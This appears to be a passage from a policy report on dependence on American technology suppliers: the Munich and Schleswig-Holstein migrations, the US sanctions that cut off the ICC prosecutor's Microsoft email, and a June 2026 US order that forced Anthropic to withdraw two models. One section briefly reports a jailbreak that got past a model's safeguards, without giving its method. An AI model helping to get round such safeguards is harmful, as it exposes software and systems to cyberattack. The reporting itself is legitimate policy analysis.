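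Other governments may not save as much. In a study, Digitale Verwaltung Schweiz, a Swiss public body for digital administration, warned of high costs, extra work for staff and lost functions when authorities leave Microsoft 365 (reported in Netzwoche, *So aufwändig wird die Microsoft-365-Ablösung für Schweizer Verwaltungen*, 2026). Microsoft 365 combines office programs with cloud services, so its customers have more to replace than people who use only Word and Outlook.

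### Where the two cases differ

Munich's project lost its political majority. In Schleswig-Holstein, the conservative CDU leads the programme and governs with the Greens, and the opposition mostly criticises how the programme is managed rather than its aim. In September 2025 the state parliament rejected a critical motion and adopted one from the governing parties, according to the minutes of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag (2025). The next state election, due in 2027, will test that support before most of the Windows computers have been switched to another system.

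Specialist software has delayed both migrations. Munich never moved about a sixth of its desktops. In Schleswig-Holstein, the remaining 20 per cent of workplaces outside the tax administration still need Word or Excel because particular applications depend on them. The tax offices follow a timetable that the finance ministers of all the states have agreed. The courts also share several programs with other states, as the *EDV-Länderbericht Schleswig-Holstein* (2022) shows, and one state cannot easily change these alone.

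Both also had to exchange documents with authorities that used Microsoft Office. Munich wrote its own tool, WollMux, to manage templates and letterheads, but it could not change what its correspondents used. Schleswig-Holstein is moving alongside other authorities, and each one that joins makes it a little easier for the others to stay with open software. heise online's *Schleswig-Holstein drives forward the widespread use of open source* reports that the state's 2024 strategy includes a move to the Open Document Format, a published file format that any program can use. Germany's federal and state governments have since agreed to make open formats the standard for exchanging documents by 2027. taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026) reports that Mecklenburg-Vorpommern also plans to move more than 50,000 employees to open-source systems together with a neighbouring state.

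The two projects differ most in who does the technical work. Munich maintained its own versions of Linux and OpenOffice, so it needed staff who could keep them up to date. Schleswig-Holstein has an office to coordinate its use of open source, but it relies on Dataport and outside companies for most of the engineering, so it still depends on suppliers. Open-Xchange told the state that it already supplied eight other statewide systems in Germany. Because Open-Xchange's code is open, another company could in principle take over the work, but it would be harder to find one that could run 40,000 mailboxes at short notice.

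Schleswig-Holstein has not avoided all of Munich's mistakes. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a former digital minister of the state, thought Munich had failed to involve its employees enough. In early 2025, staff in Schleswig-Holstein were complaining of extra work and too little training, according to the trade union Verdi, quoted by c't (2025).

### How durable the dependence was

Dependence on Microsoft was reversible in both places, but reversing it took longer than most contracts and governments last. Munich took ten years after its vote to move 15,000 desktops to Linux. Schleswig-Holstein took seven years after its parliament's vote to finish switching its email. A minister who starts such a project will usually face the complaints and leave much of the benefit to a successor.

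Schleswig-Holstein (2026) argues in a presentation that neither contracts nor regulation can remove dependence on proprietary software, because knowledge and decisions remain with the supplier. It says digital sovereignty depends only on who owns and controls the technology. Munich's history fits poorly with this argument, because the city controlled its own software and still returned to Microsoft, for reasons that had at least as much to do with organisation and politics as with ownership. Microsoft's price cuts in 2003 also show that a buyer can get better terms before it owns any of the technology.

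Neither Munich nor Schleswig-Holstein had to leave Microsoft in a hurry. Schleswig-Holstein moved its mailboxes in batches, so employees still waiting could keep using Outlook. When the new database failed, the state could delay the next batch. A body that fears a sanctions order, as the International Criminal Court did when it decided to replace its Microsoft software, cannot count on that time.

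Both also had established alternatives to switch to. Open-Xchange has been developing its products for more than twenty years, and LibreOffice and Linux are mature programs that run on ordinary office computers. Leaving a cloud company or an AI developer may be easier or harder than leaving Microsoft, depending on whether a comparable substitute exists. Open-weight AI models have a much shorter record than any of the programs mentioned here.

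## Microsoft, US sanctions and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. It has 125 member states, but the United States never joined. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its then defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The United States responded by sanctioning first the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and eventually the court itself, in October 2026. Khan lost an email account that Microsoft hosted for the court. Unlike Broadcom in its dispute with Rijkswaterstaat, Microsoft had nothing to gain from Khan losing the account.

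### How Karim Khan lost the account

The Associated Press first reported the story in May 2025, in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025). The article cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft's accounts varied. In one, which Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* attributes to the news site DataNews, the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated that denial in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the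 International Criminal Court*. The denial covers the court as a customer, so it could be accurate even if Microsoft had closed Khan's account. Also in June, Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had described the suspension as a decision made in consultation with the court, and had since changed its policies.

In February 2026 British MPs asked Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, about the case. He answered that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When an MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction, Milward replied "We did" and added that the court could switch its own users on and off.

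Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises an article in The Register. Chavez writes that the correction followed reports that Microsoft had warned the court it would lose Microsoft's service entirely unless it cut Khan off.

The sanctions led to Khan losing his email account, Microsoft and the court discussed the matter beforehand, and other staff kept their email. It is still disputed who made the decision and whether Microsoft gave that warning. Both versions may be partly right, since a court administrator could have disabled Khan's account to keep everyone else's working. The correction makes it hard to believe that the court chose freely, but the evidence for an ultimatum comes from press reports.

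In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked how the British government would ensure that foreign companies could not unexpectedly withdraw software from public bodies. The government's reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), cited Microsoft's strong denial that it had blocked Khan's email. That denial had little bearing on Britain's exposure, because American law could require American companies to cut off services whatever had happened to Khan's account.

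### How sanctions bind a supplier

In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order allowing sanctions on people who help the court to investigate or prosecute officials whose governments have not accepted its jurisdiction. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) puts such people on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, which freezes any assets they have in the United States and generally bars American companies from doing business with them. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025) made the order part of federal regulations from July 2025. According to an AP report carried by the broadcaster WOKV, anyone giving sanctioned people "financial, material, or technological support" risks heavy fines and prison. Hosting an email account could easily count as technological support.

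A contract cannot override this prohibition, because it settles only what Microsoft and its customer owe each other. Microsoft would face American penalties for keeping a promise to maintain the service, even though the customer might win damages if it broke that promise. Only the US government can lift the prohibition, for example through a licence that permits certain dealings for a time. When it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, on 18 August 2026, it gave companies until 17 September to wind down their dealings with her, according to Willkie's *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026).

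Microsoft's customer was the court, which had not itself been sanctioned at the time. But the court was using Microsoft's service to give an email account to Khan, who had been sanctioned, so Microsoft could have been serving a sanctioned person if it changed nothing. It could remove that risk by having the account closed or, if the court refused, by ending the contract.

The rules also reach people and organisations outside the United States. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that they can be liable for "causing" an American company to break the sanctions. The US government can also sanction them for giving "material support" to someone on the list. An employer that keeps equipping a sanctioned official therefore has reason to worry that it could be held liable or sanctioned itself.

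Companies often respond to sanctions by doing more than the law clearly requires. One sanctioned judge, Kimberly Prost, told AP that an e-book had disappeared from her device. Such caution makes commercial sense. If the court had 1,800 workstations and paid a hypothetical €500 a year for each, Microsoft would receive €900,000 a year, which is not worth a dispute with the US Treasury.

European suppliers can also withdraw because of American sanctions. In September 2026 the Dutch company ProcoliX, which provides cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of sanctions, according to *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site CNews. The EU's proposed ownership rules for sensitive cloud services would not have stopped ProcoliX from leaving.

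The EU's blocking statute might have done so, since it can forbid European companies to comply with particular foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has called it the "nuclear option", according to *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026). A company that needed American customers or banks might still break the European law to comply with the sanctions. The sanctions may also fail in court, where three of the ICC's judges are suing to overturn their own listings and the executive order itself, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

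### Microsoft's assurances to European governments

Microsoft has offered European governments several kinds of protection. Chavez describes the first four in the table, and Milward told MPs about the last two.

| Assurance | How it could help | What it cannot do against a binding order |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge orders to suspend European operations | A judge could pause or overturn the order | Let Microsoft ignore the order while it stands |
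| European oversight of operations | Europeans could learn of a shutdown early and object | Free the American parent company from American law |
| Encryption keys held by the customer | Microsoft could hand over only scrambled data | Keep the service running |
| A copy of Microsoft's code in Switzerland | European partners could try to continue the service | Supply the engineers, data centres and future updates |
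| Azure Local, which can run disconnected | Some systems could keep working for a time | Cover every system, or run indefinitely |
| Customers control their own users' accounts | Microsoft need not remove a sanctioned employee itself | Protect a customer that is itself under sanctions |

Of Microsoft's promises, only the one to go to court could defeat an order rather than soften its effects. But an order to suspend European operations would be quite different from the sanction on Khan, which named one person and left Microsoft to work out the consequences. Milward made a broader promise that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end". Even then, Microsoft would have to obey the order while the case was heard, unless a judge put the order on hold.

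The Swiss copy of the code is useful only if partners are willing to use it. Partners that took over a service for a sanctioned customer would run the same risk that led ProcoliX to leave.

Milward also argued that Microsoft "would not have a business for very long" if it willingly cut off customers, and that the United States had no reason to damage one of its greatest exports. This is a good reason to think Microsoft will not choose to abandon its customers, but it is little evidence of what the US government might order.

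Suppliers can also restrict a service without a government order. Chavez notes that SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of Starlink, its satellite internet service, on its own authority because it controlled the service and set the terms. Microsoft also used its own discretion in 2025 when it disabled some of the Israeli military's subscriptions after reporting by the Guardian, a step that Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) calls positive. Contracts offer more protection in these cases because no law prevents the supplier from keeping its promises. A customer can demand notice, limits on when the supplier may suspend service, and enforceable rights to leave.

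### The court's move to openDesk

In October 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, linked the decision to the sanctions on Khan and other staff. According to osna.fm's *ICC Seeks Tech Independence, Switching to German Software*, the court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, confirmed that the court was about to sign a contract with ZenDiS, the state-backed German centre that coordinates openDesk's development. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) puts the number of workstations at about 1,800, compared with the 60,000 computers in Schleswig-Holstein's programme.

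By 25 September 2026 the court was using openDesk instead of Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The switch therefore took less than eleven months. The court is small, and its managers had an urgent reason to finish.

The cost of the move is not public, and few other details are. At the annual meeting of the court's member states in late 2025, officials said that its measures against sanctions would stay confidential to remain effective, according to Middle East Eye. Confidentiality is sensible for the court, but it means other public bodies cannot learn what the change cost or how much it disrupted the staff's work.

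Replacing office software leaves other systems in place. Benjamin Thorne, a specialist in international criminal law quoted in the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025), warned that the court's platform for managing evidence, Project Harmony, might remain a critical weakness. The court would struggle to hold hearings without its evidence, but could still hold them with an unfamiliar word processor. In September 2026 the court decided to give up all information systems owned by companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). This suggests that it still used some after replacing its office software.

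Besides preparing for a loss of software, the court made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance and paid staff months in advance, according to Nieuws.nl. The deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, called these preparations a "buffer".

### Sanctions on the whole court

By September 2026 the United States had sanctioned thirteen of the court's staff, including its president, Akane, and the two deputy prosecutors who, according to the campaign group No Peace Without Justice, have led the prosecutor's office since Khan's removal. This made it much harder to contain the problem by closing individual accounts. The court could work without one official's Microsoft account, but it could hardly work if its president and both acting prosecutors lost theirs.

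On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself. Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, reports that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, threatened to "end the ICC" unless the court dropped its own "threats". A temporary 180-day licence allows the dealings needed to keep the court running until about 7 April 2027.

The State Department says this period gives member countries time to make progress on American concerns about the court, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The United States is therefore using the threat of a cut-off to bargain with the court's member governments. As in Hirschman's account of trade, the United States would lose little without the court's business, while the court could have trouble functioning. Berendsen said the delay "creates scope for dialogue", but the Netherlands,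 Britain, Germany, Japan and four other countries said they strongly disagreed with the sanctions.

It is unclear how far the October sanctions affect software. Quell reports that they cut the court off from American technology companies, and Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) reports that they block services from Microsoft. But Xinhua mentions a separate exemption for information technology services. If that exemption is broad and outlasts the 180 days, American suppliers could lawfully continue much of their work. They would still need permission from the US government, which, as Chavez points out, can revoke a licence without notice.

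In either case, the court's early start looks wise. Its switch to openDesk may have taken almost eleven months, but the licence gives it about six. If the court had waited until October 2026, it might have had to change its office software under a deadline while also looking for new banks and insurers.

### What other governments can infer

The case shows that a state can use ordinary office software to pursue its policies abroad. The court had not broken its contract, and Microsoft had no commercial reason to cut off Khan. The usual checks on price and security would not have revealed the risk, which came from American law and a political dispute.

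The case is much weaker evidence that the United States would cut off an allied ministry. The American government openly wants to dismantle the ICC, and most governments have no comparable dispute with the United States. Chavez also describes such cut-offs as rare. But the alliance alone did not reassure British MPs, who reminded Milward that Trump had threatened tariffs on eight NATO allies over Greenland in January 2026. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models in June 2026 also affected users in allied countries, though it did not single out any of those countries.

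Finnish researchers quoted by Demokraatti think the October sanctions could be the point at which Europe starts to reduce its reliance on American technology. The court's experience supports preparing an alternative for essential systems but does not show that every ministry should leave Microsoft. A ministry with no sanctioned staff would pay the full cost of moving to avoid a problem that may never arise.

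An allied government is probably more likely to see one of its judges or regulators sanctioned than to have a whole ministry cut off. If an official were sanctioned, the government's suppliers might ask it to remove that person's access, as Microsoft reportedly asked the court to do. The government could prepare by keeping a separate email and document service ready for sanctioned officials, which would cost far less than replacing everyone's software.

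## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop supplying its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to foreign nationals without a licence. Within hours Anthropic had switched both off for everyone, including Americans. Unlike the sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which named people and later an institution that the American government had a quarrel with, the order affected every foreign user at once, including allied governments that had no part in the dispute behind it.

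### From release to restoration

Anthropic had released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives vetted organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models so that they can find and repair weaknesses in software.

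The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times repost of a Bloomberg article, quotes the letter. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before Anthropic supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

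Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes them as major American companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It did not cover Fable 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the terms "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

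The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, just under nineteen days after the shutdown. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the model remained available only to approved American organisations after 30 June. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on when its international partners could use the model.

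### A letter in place of a regulation

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, while a new regulation can require public notice and comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The government does not publish them, so other companies may not know that a restriction exists.

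According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the American law firm Mayer Brown, the letter of 12 June relied on two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about those services, but it knows of no earlier case in which the department used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

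Lawyers also disputed whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The parameters of a hosted model stay in the American data centre, and only questions and answers cross the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the department might have meant to control: the parameters, the model's answers, and access to the running model. Export law fits the parameters best, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers. The law arguably also covers answers that contain information needed for a cyberattack. It is far from clear that the law covers access to the running model, which is what the department restricted.

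The department's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 weaken its case. They say that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and they were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The bill does not settle the point, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.

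Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. Five days later, an Anthropic customer called Legion, an American legal software company that employs Canadian developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

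The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of the practical reason for the case. The department did not have to give up its reading of the law to lift them, so it could send a similar letter to Anthropic or another developer. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

### The security dispute

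Lutnick did not explain the danger in his first letter. Both sides agree that the letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, said the jailbreak gave users nearly a working cyber weapon. By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it refused. An official told Politico, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export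 controls on latest AI models*). The worry had some basis. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added, so a serious failure of those safeguards would matter a great deal.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the weaknesses it exposed were minor, and that several older and less capable models could find the same weaknesses. It added that thousands of hours of testing before the release, some of it by the American and British governments, had found no general way round the safeguards. During the shutdown it trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

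The government did not publish its evidence with the order, and Anthropic had run its tests itself, so outsiders could not easily judge which side was right. Many specialists sided with Anthropic. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that an open letter with more than 170 signatories warned that the order deprived defenders of their best tools while China was catching up.

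Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Defense Department had already designated a supply-chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the order. But the government was also concerned about at least one other developer. At its request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June only to a small group of approved customers. Even if the concern was genuine, the government treated the two companies unequally, because OpenAI received a request before its model's release, while Anthropic received an order after its models were already out.

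### What foreign users lost

Every foreign user lost access to both models, but the harm to each depended on what it had built on them in three days. News articles and speeches often did not distinguish between organisations that used the models, those that expected to, and those that might have.

| User | Position before 12 June | Loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion, with developers in Canada | Used Fable 5 to build and run its product | Fable 5 until 1 July | Its court complaint |
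| Security teams in allied countries | Some could use Mythos 5 | Their strongest tool for finding weaknesses | Press and think-tank accounts |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Had an offer of access to Mythos, with terms unsettled | Time | EU officials |
| British hospitals | Were running pilots, according to an MP | Unclear | The MP's statement |

Legion's loss is the best documented. In its complaint, Legion calls Fable 5 "integral" to its platform, though a plaintiff has reason to stress its losses, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Woodward and Rogoyski write that other businesses also used the models in their daily operations and had to stop mid-task.

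Security teams probably lost the most useful tool, because Mythos 5's greatest advantage over other models is finding software weaknesses. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) confirms that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. Neither measures the effect, for example by counting the weaknesses that went unrepaired.

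ENISA was still waiting for the access it expected when the models were withdrawn. In early June, an ENISA source said access "has not yet been confirmed", according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The agency began testing Mythos 5 in September. The order explains only part of that delay, because Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating the nature and scope of the access.

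The claim about hospitals comes from Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, who said that British researchers had been studying the switched-off model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. The claim about researchers is well supported, since Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Carns named no hospital in the statement Bracy quotes, and a hospital would have had only three days to start a pilot unless it was using an earlier version.

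Most users could easily return to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had sold before Fable 5 came out, or switch to a rival such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A ministry that used Claude to summarise letters would hardly have noticed. In a hypothetical example, a department gets £12m of value a year from an AI service. Losing it completely for nineteen days would cost about £620,000, while falling back on a model that is 90 per cent as useful would cost about £62,000. If an order covered every American model and the department needed six months to find a replacement, it would lose £6m.

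Woodward and Rogoyski find that business and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, and that the usual checks on suppliers missed this risk because they test for failures by the supplier. Anthropic, however, stopped providing the service because the law required it to. Legion claims a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), but it sued the US government, with which it had no contract.

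The model that returned on 1 July was also slightly different. Anthropic admits that the new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. This made the product a little worse for programmers at the same price. The change resulted from a negotiation between Anthropic and its home government, in which no foreign customer took part.

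### What allied governments asked for

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the shutdown. French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models from American companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". He also argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

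Macron's threat to buy elsewhere had limited force because the strongest alternatives were also American or Chinese. Other governments mostly asked for better treatment. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told Euronews (2026) that the United States would struggle to find a more trusted partner than Europe. Britain spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article relies on an unnamed source, though DW also reports the refusal.

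The main idea to come out of the meeting was a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use the most advanced American models, chiefly to defend their networks. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that the scheme's supporters raised it with Lutnick. Accounts differ on how far it got. Stargardter writes that the leaders discussed it, while *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that their meeting with Trump and the AI companies did not deal with the order and produced nothing conclusive.

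Nine days after the summit, Lutnick used the same phrase for the organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5, which were American. The day before, The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) had reported that the EU was negotiating with the White House for access to a private company's product.

Lifting the order did not restore equal access. In September Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA did not receive it, and Anthropic declined to submit it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The institute had not lost access to American developers in general, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release a week earlier. A supplier can evidently withhold its newest model from an ally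 even when no export order requires it to.

### A cut-off without a demand

The June order confirms that a foreign official can cut off a government's access to a frontier model without notice, leaving the government with no claim against the supplier. It is much weaker evidence that the United States uses this power to bargain with buyers. Lutnick asked foreign customers for nothing, and American customers lost the models too. Chavez describes the order as a general withdrawal of a product from foreign markets, not an action against any one country. *The Anthropic episode*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, likewise treats the order as a badly designed security measure and rejects the popular description of it as a kill switch for Europe.

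Woodward and Rogoyski nevertheless compare the order to the closing of one of Farrell and Newman's chokepoints. The legal means are the same, since a state gave orders to a company that others depend on. But the purpose was different, which matters for a theory of bargaining power. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court in October 2026, with their 180-day licence and their list of American concerns, are a far clearer case of a state threatening a cut-off to obtain something.

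Only Anthropic made concessions. It promised American officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, teams to work on the government's priorities and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Still, when the controls ended, Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had made such reviews voluntary. Foreign customers had lost their service during a dispute in which the government was pressuring their supplier.

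Foreign customers may still have influenced the outcome as a group. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Keohane and Nye would expect this kind of mutual dependence to restrain a powerful state, and the controls did last less than three weeks. But Anthropic also repaired the fault during that time, and the available evidence does not establish whether the repair or the government's concern about confidence mattered more. No one has reported that Britain's request achieved anything on its own.

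The timing also kept the damage small, because nobody can be locked in to a product after three days. If the department had sent the same letter two years later, about a model that a tax authority had built into its daily work and whose predecessors Anthropic had retired, the authority might have faced months of disruption. That disruption would have made it more willing to offer something in return for an exemption, whether or not Washington had planned to ask.

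### Promises from Washington

Chavez argues that only the American government can credibly limit the power to cut off access, because no one else holds it, and proposes rules for allies and other trusted partners that keep their own security commitments. The government could cut off such a partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing a model's parameters or a serious security breach. It would normally have to name its legal authority, give notice and allow time to fix the problem. AI systems that support essential services such as health care would keep running even in an emergency. If the danger lay in a model's abilities rather than in a particular customer, the government would have to justify the breadth of its order and choose the narrowest form that worked.

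These rules might not have prevented the June shutdown. A jailbreak could count as a serious security breach, and Chavez allows faster action in a true emergency. But the department would have had to defend sorting users by nationality. As the IAPP article points out, the order did not cover an American cybercriminal but shut out a French or British specialist protecting a power grid. Under a rule requiring restrictions to take the narrowest workable form, allied defenders might at least have regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, along with the American organisations.

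Chavez would begin with contracts under the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected sales abroad, and would later put the rules into law. The order matters because a president can withdraw a promise that rests on executive authority alone. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The United States has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms. Officials have called that promise "ironclad", but it is not a law. Breaking a public promise would be politically damaging, which offers some protection. A statute would be much harder to undo, but to pass one, Congress would have to agree to restrict an emergency power it gave the executive.

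The closest precedent for a promise not to cut off a service is GPS, the American satellite navigation system. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. This was a stronger assurance than a policy statement, because a later president could not use a feature the satellites lacked. Chavez concedes that the precedent is limited, since allies now fear losing cloud and AI services altogether, and the United States can still withhold these at its discretion.

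Woodward and Rogoyski draw a less hopeful lesson from the same history. Even after 2000, the United States could still deny the civilian GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make others build their own systems. Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and the revival of Russia's GLONASS together cost tens of billions of dollars. In their view, Galileo shows that even close allies never fully believe assurances about access. They expect the problem to be worse with AI, because the models belong to private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

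Europe was already developing Galileo by 2007, so its decision to go ahead shows what allies may do after years without a firm assurance, not how they would have responded to an early one. An assurance as firm as leaving equipment off a satellite is hard to imagine for a hosted AI model, because whoever runs the data centre can always stop the service. The nearest equivalent would be a copy of the model's parameters kept in an allied country, under that country's control. Developers of closed models rarely agree to this, and it would need Washington's consent more clearly than remote access does, because export law covers parameters best.

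Copying the Galileo solution would also be harder. A navigation satellite works for many years, but a European frontier model would soon fall behind unless Europe kept paying for ever more expensive successors. This helps explain why most of the governments at Evian asked for access to be restored, despite the talk of sovereignty.

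## Britain's agreements with American AI companies

Britain had a written agreement with Anthropic when the American government ordered the company to withdraw two models in June 2026. The agreement gave Britain no right to either model, and Britain received no exemption from the order.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed this memorandum of understanding in February 2025 and later signed others. An official list in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the chip company Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere. The MP who requested the list asked how many of DSIT's AI partners had their headquarters in Britain. The minister gave no number, saying only that all five had a "significant office presence or headquarters" there. The list omits a partnership with Google Cloud that DSIT announced in July 2025.

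### What the memoranda promise

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about a page long. The two sides agree to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to continue Anthropic's research with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. They also list subjects for possible later work, including "securing the supply chain for advanced AI", the text's closest reference to continuity of supply.

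The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* followed in July 2025. In it, OpenAI and DSIT agree to look for uses of OpenAI's models across government and business, and for ways to build the data centres the government wants. The details are five sentences on what the work "may" include. The campaign group Foxglove called the agreement "hopelessly vague", according to the BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services*.

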